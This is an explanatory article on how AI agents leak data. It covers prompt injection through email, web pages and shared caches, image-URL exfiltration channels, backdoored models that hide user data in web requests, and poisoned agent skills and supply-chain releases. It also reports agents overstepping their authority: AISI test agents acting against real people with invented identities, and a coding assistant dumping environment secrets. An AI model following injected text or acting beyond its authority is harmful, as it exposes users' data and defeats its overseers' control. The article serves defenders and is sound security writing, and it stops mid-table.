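# Data theft by malicious or unmanaged AI agents, including agents created by other agents

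## How an AI agent can send data out

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. Unlike a plain chatbot, which only writes replies, it can also open a file, query a database or send an email. People give agents access to mailboxes, document stores and program code so that they can work with them, but the same access makes an agent a possible route for data theft. *Data exfiltration* is the movement of data to a party not entitled to it, whether or not anyone intended it. The term covers both a customer list that an attacker extracts through an agent and one that an agent emails to the wrong person by mistake.

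Some agents serve an attacker from the day they are installed, some run in an organisation without its approval, and some are created by another agent rather than by a person. Data gets out in much the same way in all these cases because of how agents work.

### What an agent consists of

The model at the centre of an agent only takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Ordinary software around it, called the *agent framework*, carries out actions such as opening a mailbox. The framework builds the model's input from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and a description of the available *tools*, which are operations the framework can carry out, such as a file search or a web request. When the model's output contains a tool request, the framework runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the input and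 calls the model again on the longer text. The loop stops when the model produces an answer with no tool request. One question from a user can set off dozens of these rounds, and the user may see only the output of the last one.

Most useful tools need a *credential*, a password or digital key that proves to a mail server or database on whose behalf a request is made. The framework often holds the user's own credentials, so the mail server treats an email from the agent exactly like one from the user.

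Many frameworks also give the agent a *memory*, which consists of notes that the framework stores in files and adds to the agent's input in later sessions. Hostile text can get into these notes and stay there. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification scheme for autonomous agents, gives the example of OpenClaw, an agent that runs on its user's computer, where an attack that alters the memory files survives a restart. The attacker doesn't need permission to edit those files, because an ordinary conversation with the agent can be enough to plant the text, according to *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents.

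Larger tasks often go to several agents. An *orchestrator* is an agent that divides a task and hands the parts to other agents. A *subagent* is an agent created by another agent, its parent, to do part of a task. It has its own loop, input and list of tools, and the framework determines how much of the parent's access it inherits. The parent uses a subagent much as it uses a tool, by sending a request and getting text back.

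### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

A model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and any material the framework has fetched, such as an email, as one sequence of tokens. *Prompt injection* exploits this. It is text in material an agent reads that the agent follows as if its user had written it, and the victim of the theft is the user. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025) says he named it after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which someone directly tricks a model into giving an embarrassing answer.

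Prompt injection is harder to prevent than SQL injection, a similar attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text directly into an SQL command, the visitor can type SQL that the database will execute. Developers prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent protection. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, with no internal distinction between instructions and data. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and the CV contains a hidden line telling the model to approve the candidate, the model receives both the request and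 the hidden line as text. The post concludes that injection may never have a complete fix, and that designers should treat the model as "inherently confusable", meaning that an outsider can manipulate it into using privileges the outsider lacks.

Developers wrap each part of a model's input in tags that mark its role (system prompt, user, tool result), and they train models to give tool results no authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much these tags affect the way a model processes text. They trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity which tag a piece of text was under, using the same text under every tag so that only the tag could make a difference. They then ran the classifiers on a conversation about gardening, where the results depended on the style of the text and hardly at all on its tags. The classifiers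 identified passages in the style of the model's own reasoning as reasoning with 85% probability under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as user text.

The same researchers then tested data theft by asking an agent to summarise a web page that hid a command to upload a file of secrets from the agent's machine. They tested OpenAI models from 2025. The command alone worked 26% of the time on one small open model and at most 2% of the time on the others. When the page also contained forged reasoning in the model's own style, the success rate rose to between 56% and 70%.

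Training helps against familiar kinds of attack, and newer models may well resist more of them. But an attacker can keep trying. If each hostile email had an independent 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one in a hundred would work is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Willison similarly criticizes products advertised as catching 95% of attacks, because in web security that is "very much a failing grade".

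### The three conditions

A model that follows a stranger's instruction has not yet lost any data. For an injection to end in theft, the agent has to combine three capabilities, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta":

- Access to private data, which includes passwords and keys as well as documents.
- Exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for text or images under an attacker's control to get into the model's input.
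- An *outward channel*, meaning any action by which the agent can make data reach an outside party.

Untrusted content includes web pages, incoming mail, tool results and, as *Agents That Know Too Much* points out, messages from other agents. Outward channels include public comments and images as well as messages. If an agent's answer includes an image whose web address contains stolen text, the software that loads the image sends that text to whoever runs the server.

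Users can give an agent all the abilities needed for data theft without noticing. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents, encourages people to mix tools from different makers, and sometimes a single connector provides every ability. Willison's example is GitHub's official connector, which could read public issue reports (anyone can file one), access private code repositories, and propose code changes that could expose the private material.

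### A contract leaves a mailbox

In a hypothetical case, Anna buys parts for a small manufacturer and has an assistant that can search, read and send her email. The attacker knows only her email address. *Trident* (2026), a proposal for securing agents, assumes roughly this kind of attacker, who can write the content of an email or a web page and see what arrives at their own address, but cannot tamper with the model, the system prompt or the tools.

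1. The attacker sends Anna an email about a delivery. Further down, it contains a passage phrased as a request to her assistant to pass the latest supplier contract to an outside address.
2. Anna asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail. The framework puts her request into the model's input.
3. The model's output asks for the new messages. The framework fetches them with Anna's credential and adds them to the input, so her request and the attacker's passage now stand in the same text.
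4. The model continues that text. Its next output, where a summary should have come, is a search for the contract. Anna runs such searches herself every week.
5. The framework adds the contract to the input, and the model's next output is a request to send it to the attacker's address. The credential is valid, so the mail server accepts the message.
6. The model produces an accurate summary of the morning's mail. Anna reads it and notices nothing.

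The attacker never learned a password, and each piece of software worked as designed. Attackers are already trying broadly similar methods. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security firm Barracuda had found phishing emails aimed at both human readers and AI assistants.

The theft fails if any one of the three conditions is missing. If the assistant could open only a folder of newsletters, the search in step 4 would not find the contract. If the framework gave the model no text written by outsiders, the attacker's passage would never enter the input, unless a colleague forwarded the email. If the assistant could write drafts but not send them, and had no other way to send data out, the contract would end up in an unsent draft. In that last case the injection might still succeed, and an assistant with the right tools could still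 delete Anna's mail on the attacker's orders.

In practice vendors have mostly gone for the outward channel. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers or he himself had seen this kind of attack, and says the makers usually fixed them by closing the exit. That is understandable, since an assistant without private data or incoming mail would be of little use to Anna. It is also harder than it looks. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, reported three ways to make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, leak company data through an email, more than a year after the disclosure of a similar attack called EchoLeak. The victim did not have to open the email. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, an Italian news report on the findings, describes the exits:

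- Copilot put the data into the address of an image, and Microsoft's search engine Bing requested that address from the attacker's server.
- Copilot saved a file containing a link with the data in it, and Microsoft's own background processes followed the link, even after the chat had ended.
- Copilot ran code that contacted the attacker's server directly, although Microsoft's documentation stated that the environment for such code blocked outgoing traffic.

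Microsoft patched all three between 17 September and 15 November 2026, and there are no known thefts that used them.

An agent that is malicious from the start needs only private data and a way to send it out. It does not need untrusted content, because it already has the instruction to steal. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment called BACK-REVEAL, in which researchers trained three openly available models to react to certain ordinary phrases in a conversation. When one of these phrases appeared, the agent looked up what its memory held about the user and hid it in a web request to the attacker's server. The trigger worked more than 94% of the time, while scores on a standard test of conversational ability fell by less than 1%, so a buyer who tested the model for quality would have seen nothing odd. The user profiles were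 synthetic and the tools ran in isolation, so the experiment is good evidence that such theft is feasible, but not that it is common. Filters for hostile text do not help because no such text arrives while the agent is running, as *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) observes of a similar attack.

### The same theft with three agents

Suppose Anna's firm now replaces the assistant with a group of agents, partly for safety. An orchestrator can only exchange messages with Anna and two subagents. One subagent, the reader, can search and open mail but not send it, and the other, the sender, can send mail but not open the mailbox. Someone who checks each agent's tools separately will find no problem, because only the reader's tools give access to private data and untrusted content, and only the sender's tools can send data out.

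Anna asks for her summary again. The reader opens the attacker's email, finds the contract, and returns a report containing the contract and a note that it must go to the outside address. The report enters the orchestrator's input in the same stream as Anna's request, and the orchestrator then gives the sender a job. The sender, which has never seen the attacker's email, follows its parent's instruction and sends the contract.

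The orchestrator met all three conditions the whole time, since the contract and the hostile text both passed through its input and it could direct an agent that sends data out. Checking a list of each agent's own tools therefore misses the risk, which depends on everything that can reach or leave an agent through the others. Agents can also be linked without exchanging messages. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) uses the term "cross-agent trifectas" for cases where one agent reads sensitive data and writes a file, and another agent later opens the file and sends the contents out.

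Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026), in *OMNI-LEAK*, built a group of agents much like Anna's and attacked it. One subagent queried a personnel database, another sent notification emails, and an orchestrator coordinated them. The database had a private table of employees' social security numbers that only privileged users could access. The attacker couldn't access it but could place text in the public table. When a privileged user asked something harmless, such as which department a colleague worked in, the database agent read this text and fetched the numbers. It then got the orchestrator to have the notification agent email them to the attacker. The access control worked as designed, since the user who asked the question was allowed to see the private table. The researchers tested five models with 3,000 runs each, and all but Claude Sonnet 4 leaked data under at least one version of the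 attack. Those models are now old and the largest tables had 100 rows, so the experiment is better evidence about the design than about how often a current product would fail.

In a 2025 demonstration reported by Willison, the security firm PromptArmor showed the same division of labour in a commercial product, Google's coding tool Antigravity. A poisoned web page made the tool's agent collect credentials and code from the user's workspace, and a browser subagent then sent them out by visiting a malicious site.

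*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) shows how an agent can break a security rule by combining skills that each comply with it. Skills are add-on packages that extend what an agent can do. Suppose a rule forbids anything that has both file reading and outgoing network access. A skill with only file reading passes, and so does a skill with only network access, but an agent that has both skills fails. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents that cannot reach a forbidden capability separately may reach it together if it requires two other capabilities at once. The proof needs only three capabilities, and the paper does not claim that it is mathematically new. It criticizes the practice of approving components one by one and then treating the combination as approved.

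## When an agent counts as malicious, compromised or unmanaged

Anna's assistant sent a contract to a thief, although her firm had approved the assistant and could have switched it off at any time. A colleague might run an agent that nobody else in the firm knows about and that only tidies his spreadsheets. People call both kinds of agent "rogue", which mixes up two questions: whose purpose the agent serves, and whether an accountable person knows about it, limits it and can stop it.

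### Purpose and management

Most agents serve their user or the organisation that runs them. A *compromised agent* is a legitimate agent that has been made to serve an attacker. A *malicious agent* is one built, configured or planted to serve an attacker from the start.

An agent of any of these kinds is managed if the same accountable person or team knows of it, limits it and can stop it. If any of those conditions fails, it is an *unmanaged agent*. Purpose and management vary independently, which gives six combinations:

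| | Managed | Unmanaged |
|---|---|---|
| **Serves the organisation** | Anna's assistant on a normal day | A coding agent that a developer installed on a work laptop without telling anyone |
| **Compromised** | Anna's assistant once it follows the attacker's email | The developer's coding agent once a poisoned software package puts it to work |
| **Malicious** | An approved assistant whose model someone trained to steal | An agent that an intruder adds to the firm's systems unnoticed |

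An approved assistant could still be malicious. A firm could test a model like those in the BACK-REVEAL experiment, register it and give it an owner without detecting that it was designed to steal data.

Attackers have compromised agents outside the laboratory. Docker, which makes tools for software developers, describes a campaign called s1ngularity, in which attackers put a credential-stealing script into a package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The script checked each machine for a coding agent that was already installed and told it to search for secrets. The script worked the same way whether or not the IT department had approved the agent.

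Unmanaged agents can leak data while working for their owners. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* reports that more than 1,800 exposed copies of OpenClaw were leaking keys and credentials within a week of its launch in January 2026. The people who installed them presumably wanted an assistant and did not intend to expose data.

It is hard to tell from an agent's behaviour whose purpose it serves. In July 2026 the security firm Sophos reported that ordinary coding agents were setting off detection rules written to catch attackers. One rule, more than five years old, detects a formatting trick that malicious scripts used to disguise their commands, and agents now format commands in a similar way. When a command fails, agents also try one tool after another, much as a human intruder would.

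An agent can be compromised and still do its job well. Anna's assistant stole the contract and then wrote her an accurate summary of her mail. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, an April 2025 Microsoft paper by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, calls this "agent action abuse", in which the agent keeps its original intent and takes on the attacker's as well.

### Microsoft's definitions

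The 2025 paper gives the most precise vocabulary for how hostile agents get into a system. It came from Microsoft's AI Red Team, a group that attacks the company's own AI products to find their weaknesses, and the team also interviewed outside developers. Four of its definitions matter here:

- *Agent compromise* is the takeover of an existing agent, through new instructions or a model that the attacker controls, in a way that breaks its guardrails and brings something malicious into the agent or the system. In the paper's example, a user's prompt rewrites an agent's instructions so that it refuses the next user's legitimate request.
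- *Agent injection* is the introduction of new malicious agents into an existing multi-agent system. An attacker with access to the system's code might add an agent that hands over restricted data whenever someone asks a particular question. Or the attacker might add ten agents that all vote the same way to a system that decides by consensus.
- *Agent impersonation* is the introduction of a malicious agent that poses as an existing one and that the other agents accept. If a system already has an agent named "security_agent", for example, the attacker adds a second one with the same name and receives the work meant for the first.
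- *Agent provisioning poisoning* is tampering with the method by which new agents are deployed, so that they contain something malicious or are malicious outright. The definition expressly covers "agents deployed by users, other agents, or other mechanisms". In the example, an attacker adds a step to the deployment process that appends text to each new agent's system prompt, and the text makes the agent misbehave only when a user's request contains a certain pattern.

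Agent injection, which adds an agent, is easy to confuse with prompt injection, which adds text to an existing agent's input. Bryan and colleagues list prompt injection separately and consider it potentially the most significant failure, because it can lead to many of the others.

Provisioning poisoning is a particular problem for anyone who relies on an approval process. An agent that an intruder adds by hand may be missing from the firm's register, but one from a poisoned deployment process arrives through the proper channel, with an owner and a register entry, so it looks managed even though it is malicious.

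The words "other agents" extend the problem to subagents. When an orchestrator creates a subagent and writes its instructions, the orchestrator is the method of deployment. If Anna's orchestrator had created its sender after reading the attacker's note, it could have instructed the new agent to steal the data. The paper's example assumes an attacker who has broken into the deployment process, but on a plain reading the definition also covers an attacker who has only sent an email.

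How long an agent stays compromised depends largely on its memory. Bryan and colleagues showed this with an email assistant that could choose what to remember. An ordinary-looking question about technical documentation also contained a request to forward certain future replies to another address. The assistant answered the sender and then forwarded the thread to the attacker. It kept processing unrelated email correctly, and it would stay compromised until someone found and deleted the note in its memory.

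Microsoft revised the taxonomy in June 2026. The first version had been largely a forecast, whereas the second drew on a year of attacks by the red team on working systems. It added seven kinds of failure:

- *Agentic supply chain compromise*: a plug-in, prompt template or other outside component carries hostile instructions in plain language, with no malicious code.
- *Goal hijacking*: instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's final goal without fully compromising the agent.
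- *Inter-agent trust escalation*: a compromised agent claims a false identity or inflated permissions, and an orchestrator accepts the claim unchecked.
- *Visual attacks on computer-use agents*: images or screen elements that look harmless to people contain instructions for an agent that operates a graphical interface.
- *Session context contamination*: material that enters early in a long session biases later steps, although no single step looks wrong.
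- *MCP and plug-in abuse*: an attacker exploits the protocols that connect agents to tools, for instance through a false tool description.
- *Capability disclosure*: an agent reveals its tools or the rules for when it asks permission, which helps an attacker plan the next step.

Goal hijacking makes the first of the two questions harder to answer, since an agent can start serving an attacker's goals without any visible break in its work. Microsoft also expects new developments to add further failures to the list, including autonomous agent spawning, in which agents create other agents by themselves.

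### What "without user control" can mean

None of Microsoft's four definitions depends on whether anyone manages the agent. People usually describe an unmanaged agent as running "without user control", which can mean that the user never consented to its creation, does not know it exists, cannot limit it or cannot stop it. Any one of these can be true without the others.

**Consent to creation** means that someone agreed to the agent being created or installed. Developers had not agreed in the Cline incident of 2026, when a tampered release of a coding tool installed a second agent on their machines. More often someone does consent, but in terms broad enough to cover things they never pictured. A user who lets an orchestrator "use subagents where helpful" has agreed to agents whose number and instructions nobody has yet decided.

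Consent to an agent's actions has a similar weakness. Microsoft's red team found ways around human approval more consistently than it exploited any other weakness, in part by sending people so many requests that they stopped reading them. Tools that remember approvals send fewer requests, but the stored approvals can expose secrets. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks before it runs certain commands. If the user chooses "don't ask again", it stores that choice in a settings file on the user's machine, as InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) explains. If the approved command contained a password, the file could contain it too, and some developers published the file with their code, probably without thinking about what it recorded. Smith (2026) reports in *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* that the security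 firm Apiiro found 2,539 distinct secrets in 1,994 public repositories, including database passwords and keys to online services.

**Knowledge** of an agent can mean knowing only that it exists, or also knowing what it is doing. Bryan and colleagues recommend giving every agent a unique identifier and keeping a log that ties each action to the agent that performed it. Someone has to read the log for it to give any warning, but without it even a diligent owner cannot find out what happened.

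**Limits** count only if software outside the model enforces them. An instruction not to send mail outside the company does not count, because a prompt injection can override it. A firm can limit agents it does not know about, for example by blocking all outgoing traffic to unknown servers.

**Power to stop** an agent means being able to end its process, withdraw its credentials and deal with any subagents or scheduled jobs it has left behind. An administrator may have the technical power to do this for every agent in the company and still be unable to use it against one that isn't on any list.

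Whether an agent is managed depends on how it is controlled now, not on whether anyone originally consented to it. If Anna's IT department discovers an agent that installed itself, sets proper limits on it and assigns it an owner, the agent becomes managed. An agent that everyone agreed to can also become unmanaged if people later lose control of it.

### Three hard cases

For a subagent to count as managed, it seems sensible to require that a person has approved that kind of subagent, and that the framework records each one so that the person can look it up. Suppose Anna's orchestrator creates a subagent to sort invoices, and it finishes two minutes later without anyone hearing of it. If managing an agent required someone to know of it individually, almost every system that creates subagents would be unmanaged and the label would be useless.

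On that reading, the invoice subagent is managed if software enforces its limits and it stops when the orchestrator stops. It would become unmanaged if it scheduled a job that kept running after the orchestrator shut down, or obtained a credential that nobody knew to withdraw. The orchestrator's approval is not enough to make the subagent managed, because it may not cover such a job or credential.

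hoop.dev, a company that sells access controls, gives a hypothetical example in *DLP for AI Coding Agents*. A contractor leaves a firm, but his coding agent remains in the system that automatically builds and tests the firm's software. The agent can still read internal code, and its suggestions can include passwords or customers' personal data. A developer who runs the suggested code may then write those secrets into a log or a shared repository.

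This agent became unmanaged when the contractor left, although its software had not changed, so someone who inspects only the code or the permissions will miss the difference. The same person or team also has to meet all the conditions. After leaving, the contractor still knows about the agent but has no right to access it, while an administrator could stop it but may not know it exists.

**The attacker's own agents.** Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

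The attackers built a framework around Claude Code. People chose the targets, and an orchestrator broke each attack into small technical jobs for subagents, which looked for weaknesses, tested stolen credentials, moved between systems and extracted data. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People approved the move from exploring a network to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. In Anthropic's example of a theft from a database, Claude worked for two to six hours and the human operator for five to twenty minutes.

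The stolen data included account details, system configurations and sensitive operational information, which Claude sorted by its value to an intelligence service. In the database example, it also extracted password hashes, the scrambled form in which systems store passwords. Claude also reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic's account is detailed, but the company was investigating the use of its own product, and its report includes no victims' names or technical traces that an outsider could check.

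Claude was a legitimate model, but these agents were malicious because the attackers had configured them for espionage. The attackers managed the agents, in that they knew about them, set approval points and could stop them at will, but the victims had no such knowledge or control. The accountable person in the definition therefore has to answer to the organisation whose data is at risk, which makes these agents unmanaged.

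These agents belonged to someone else, so even a perfect register of the victims' own agents would not have helped. Against an attack like this, an organisation depends on ordinary defences such as patched software and well-guarded credentials. Anthropic was the only outside party that could stop the agents directly, and it spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it identified them.

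### What an agent can do and what it may do

Some agents lose data with no attacker involved. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security vendor Cyera, lists 188 cases in which AI agents did damage without an attacker. The list covers damage in general, so it doesn't show how often agents lose data.

The terms malicious, compromised and unmanaged depend on the difference between an agent's capability and its authority. Its capability is everything its tools and credentials let it do, and its authority is what the responsible person has authorised it to do. When Anna asks for a summary of her mail, she authorises the assistant to read the morning's messages, but it may also be able to read ten years of mail and write to anyone. When the mail server checks the assistant's credential, it establishes only what the assistant is capable of doing.

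The largest documented leak of this kind began with developers' routine requests for coding agents to make a change and attach screenshots from before and after. Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, explains that GitHub's command-line program could add text to a proposed change but could not attach an image. A person would drag the image into a browser, but agents that worked through typed commands could not do that. They instead put the screenshots in new public repositories, where anyone could see them, and linked to them from the private discussion for reviewers.

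*PixelLeak*, a September 2026 report by the security firm Glow, counted more than 13,000 internal images that developers' agents had published in public repositories without authorisation. The developers worked at over 300 organisations, and the images included customer billing records and an internal payments console. The agents could create public repositories because the developers' accounts could. Glow also reproduced the unauthorised publishing in its laboratory.

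Most of these agents were probably managed in the loose sense that a developer knew about them and could shut them down. The developers' employers had less oversight. Heaton reports that 93% of the cases were in repositories under employees' personal accounts, where checks on the company's own account would not find them. Tools that scan code for leaked passwords would also have missed the screenshots, because they read only text.

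*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, November 2026) reports that a coding assistant could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all of the computer's environment variables, which are settings that programs share and that often include passwords. It exposed live production passwords and access tokens for personnel systems, and it read whole configuration files repeatedly over 10 sessions. The task may have required one or two settings, but the assistant could read them all.

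Secrets can leave a machine this way even if the assistant never sends a message. Many coding agents use a model that runs on its maker's servers, so anything the framework adds to the model's input is sent there. Whether that counts as data exfiltration depends on whether the maker is entitled to the data. For example, a company may have agreed to share its source code without considering that its payroll passwords might be sent too.

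Agents can exceed their authority in far more elaborate ways. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how well seven models could solve a hacking exercise on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

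In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The security writer Bruce Schneier notes in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) that he had already been using the term "genie behavior" for actions like these.

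AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they did not break out of their test environment. It had also switched off the filters that model makers use against hacking. Nobody had told the agents to stay away from real people, because that had not seemed necessary. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe the exercise had no solution within its intended bounds. That explains only part of the behaviour, since agents in other runs overstepped even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

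These numbers are hard to turn into a rate. Mythos 5 was the model in 43 of the runs and overstepped in nine, about 21%. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. The conditions were unusual, and AISI could not say when the agents understood that their actions were real. The incident is good evidence that a capable agent can do such things without an attacker's instruction, but weak evidence of how often agents will do them in ordinary use.

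It also shows that knowing an agent exists can be of little help. AISI's staff had started all of these agents and could stop them, but nobody had set up monitoring to watch them as they worked. The behaviour began on 25 July, and the alarm came only on the 28th, when general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped the agents within about an hour of the alarm.

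Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls the AISI case an "authority failure" because the agents used abilities they already had. He contrasts it with a "containment failure", in which an agent defeats the controls around it. OpenAI's models did this during an evaluation in 2026, when they got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stronger barriers help against containment failures but do little against authority failures, because the agent doesn't need to get past them.

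Bryan and colleagues had described the milder form of the problem in 2025 and called it "excessive agency". In their example, a manager asks an agent for advice about an employee who is performing badly, and the agent dismisses the employee because it has access to every function of the personnel system. A well-behaved model would probably have followed a clearer instruction about its authority, but removing its access to the dismissal function would have prevented the dismissal even if the model had ignored the instruction. AISI drew a similar conclusion about its own tests. It is adding finer network controls, and its staff will have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

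## How agents are added without the user's consent

Some agents run on machines whose owners never agreed to them. An attacker can tamper with a release of software that people already use, so that an ordinary update installs an agent. An attacker can also publish a plug-in or tool that steers an agent the user already has. In other cases, an employee installs an agent that the employer never approved, so the user has consented but the organisation whose data is at risk has not.

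### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers run as a code editor extension or as a command-line program, which they download from npm. On 17 February 2026, someone published a version of the command-line program that also installed OpenClaw.

On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers set up a bot to handle issue reports on the project's public GitHub page. The bot used Claude to read and answer each new report. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the bot could run shell commands, which can start any program on the machine. The framework also pasted the issue's title into the model's prompt, so a title phrased as an instruction could take over the bot. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) acknowledges that this was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

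The bot had no permission to publish software, but it shared a cache, a store of files that GitHub keeps to speed up automated jobs, with the job that built Cline's nightly test version. An attacker who controlled the bot could replace files in the cache with their own. The nightly job, which held publishing credentials, would then run those files. The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw in late December. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) explains that the nightly credentials were as powerful as those for ordinary releases, because npm ties a credential to a package and Cline used one package for both.

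Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January and tried three more times to reach Cline, but got no substantive answer. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the bot within half an hour and began replacing its credentials, but its staff deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one working. The next day an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they held valid credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on, and on 11 February Cline told him, incorrectly, that it had revoked all the old tokens.

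At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0. Apart from the version number, the only change from the previous version was an added line that made npm also install the latest version of OpenClaw. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the security firm StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes later. Someone had published it by hand from a user account, and it lacked the signed record of origin that Cline's releases normally carried. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and marked the bad one as deprecated a few minutes later, about eight hours after its release.

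Nobody has publicly identified the attacker or proved how they got the token. Khan had noticed failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February that looked like signs of cache tampering. He thought the bot was the most obvious way in, but he could not confirm it. The Hacker News (2026) reported as fact that the attacker got in through the bot. This is probably right, though the evidence is circumstantial.

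The attack resembles the provisioning poisoning that Bryan and colleagues describe, because the extra agent came through the channel that Cline's developers use to deliver their own agent.

### What 4,000 downloads means

StepSecurity put the number of downloads at about 4,000. The technology news site LWN passed on a blog post about the incident under its original headline, *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). The download count doesn't show how many machines were affected, because npm counts every download, including those by build servers that reinstall the same package many times a day and by security firms that collect new releases.

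Cline's package had 418,545 downloads in the 30 days up to the incident, according to *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026). That averages about 4,650 every eight hours, so 4,000 is roughly Cline's normal traffic and doesn't show how many people were behind the downloads. The closest thing to a count of installations comes from Microsoft's threat intelligence team, which saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in new copies of OpenClaw that day, as The Hacker News reported. So some machines did get the agent, but there is no public figure for how many.

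The attacker stole a publishing credential from Cline, the only data theft for which there is good evidence. Cline states that nobody accessed or took users' data, based on a comparison of the files that found nothing in the release that could collect or send data. That is strong evidence about the release, but Cline could not see what happened afterwards on developers' machines. The more cautious wording in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, is that Cline reported finding no evidence that user data had been exposed.

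### Whether OpenClaw was a security risk

Cline also wrote that OpenClaw "does not pose a security risk", since it is a legitimate open-source project. The blog post that LWN quoted called it "a separate AI agent with full system access" that developers received without consent.

Likhith argues that OpenClaw is cause for alarm because it can use the terminal and the whole disk, so it can read any key or password file that its user can read. It also runs a background service that restarts with the machine and would remain after Cline was removed. Anyone who gained control of that service could run commands on the computer, and Likhith adds that older versions had a serious flaw that let attackers do this.

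Plate, who works for the security firm Endor Labs, found that the tampered release left OpenClaw's files on the disk but neither installed nor started the background service. A reader of LWN pointed out that the release fetched the newest version of OpenClaw, so flaws in old versions didn't matter, and that OpenClaw does nothing until someone gives it a key to a language model. Plate saw no need for users to change their passwords and thought the attack had "more the character of a prank". Several of LWN's readers also suspected a joke, since an attacker who can install any program on a developer's machine has far better options than an inactive agent.

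Plate's argument is stronger, because Likhith mostly describes what OpenClaw can do after someone has set it up. Still, Cline's statement is too broad. An agent with that much access is a risk on a work computer even when it is idle, because later malware could use it. The s1ngularity script looked for agents that were already installed, although to use an idle copy of OpenClaw it would also have had to supply a model key. The developers were also lucky that the attacker chose OpenClaw, since the same added line could have installed a password stealer. OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, similarly describes OpenClaw as non-malicious but classes the Cline release as malicious code.

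Whatever the risk, nobody had asked the developers about OpenClaw, and anyone who missed the news may still have it.

### Malicious skills in OpenClaw's marketplace

People who install OpenClaw on purpose can unknowingly add hostile skills from ClawHub, its public marketplace. A skill is mainly a text file of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent loads when a request seems to call for it. In early 2026, anyone with such a file and an account more than a week old could publish a skill, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026).

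The security firm Koi (2026) published the original audit in early February. Its researcher Oren Yomtov and his OpenClaw agent checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. Of these, 335 seemed to belong to a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. The skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube tools and connectors for Google's office software. Each had professional-looking documentation that listed a helper program, often called "openclaw-agent", as a requirement.

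The helper was ordinary malware, not an AI agent, and the skill was bait to get it installed. On Apple computers the malware was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It takes saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys that developers use to log in to servers. Sometimes a person would have followed the installation instructions by hand. An agent that can run commands may also follow them unprompted, as *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes for a fake Google Workspace skill.

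One skill in Koi's audit posed as a weather tool, read the file where OpenClaw stored its keys, and sent the contents to an outside address.

Estimates of how common malicious skills are vary widely. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied two other registries, which list skills from public GitHub repositories. They searched 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns and ran the 4,287 matches in isolated containers baited with fake credentials. They reviewed by hand the 762 that behaved suspiciously and confirmed 157 as malicious. Guo and colleagues also cite the security firm Snyk's count for ClawHub.

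| Count | Malicious | Examined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
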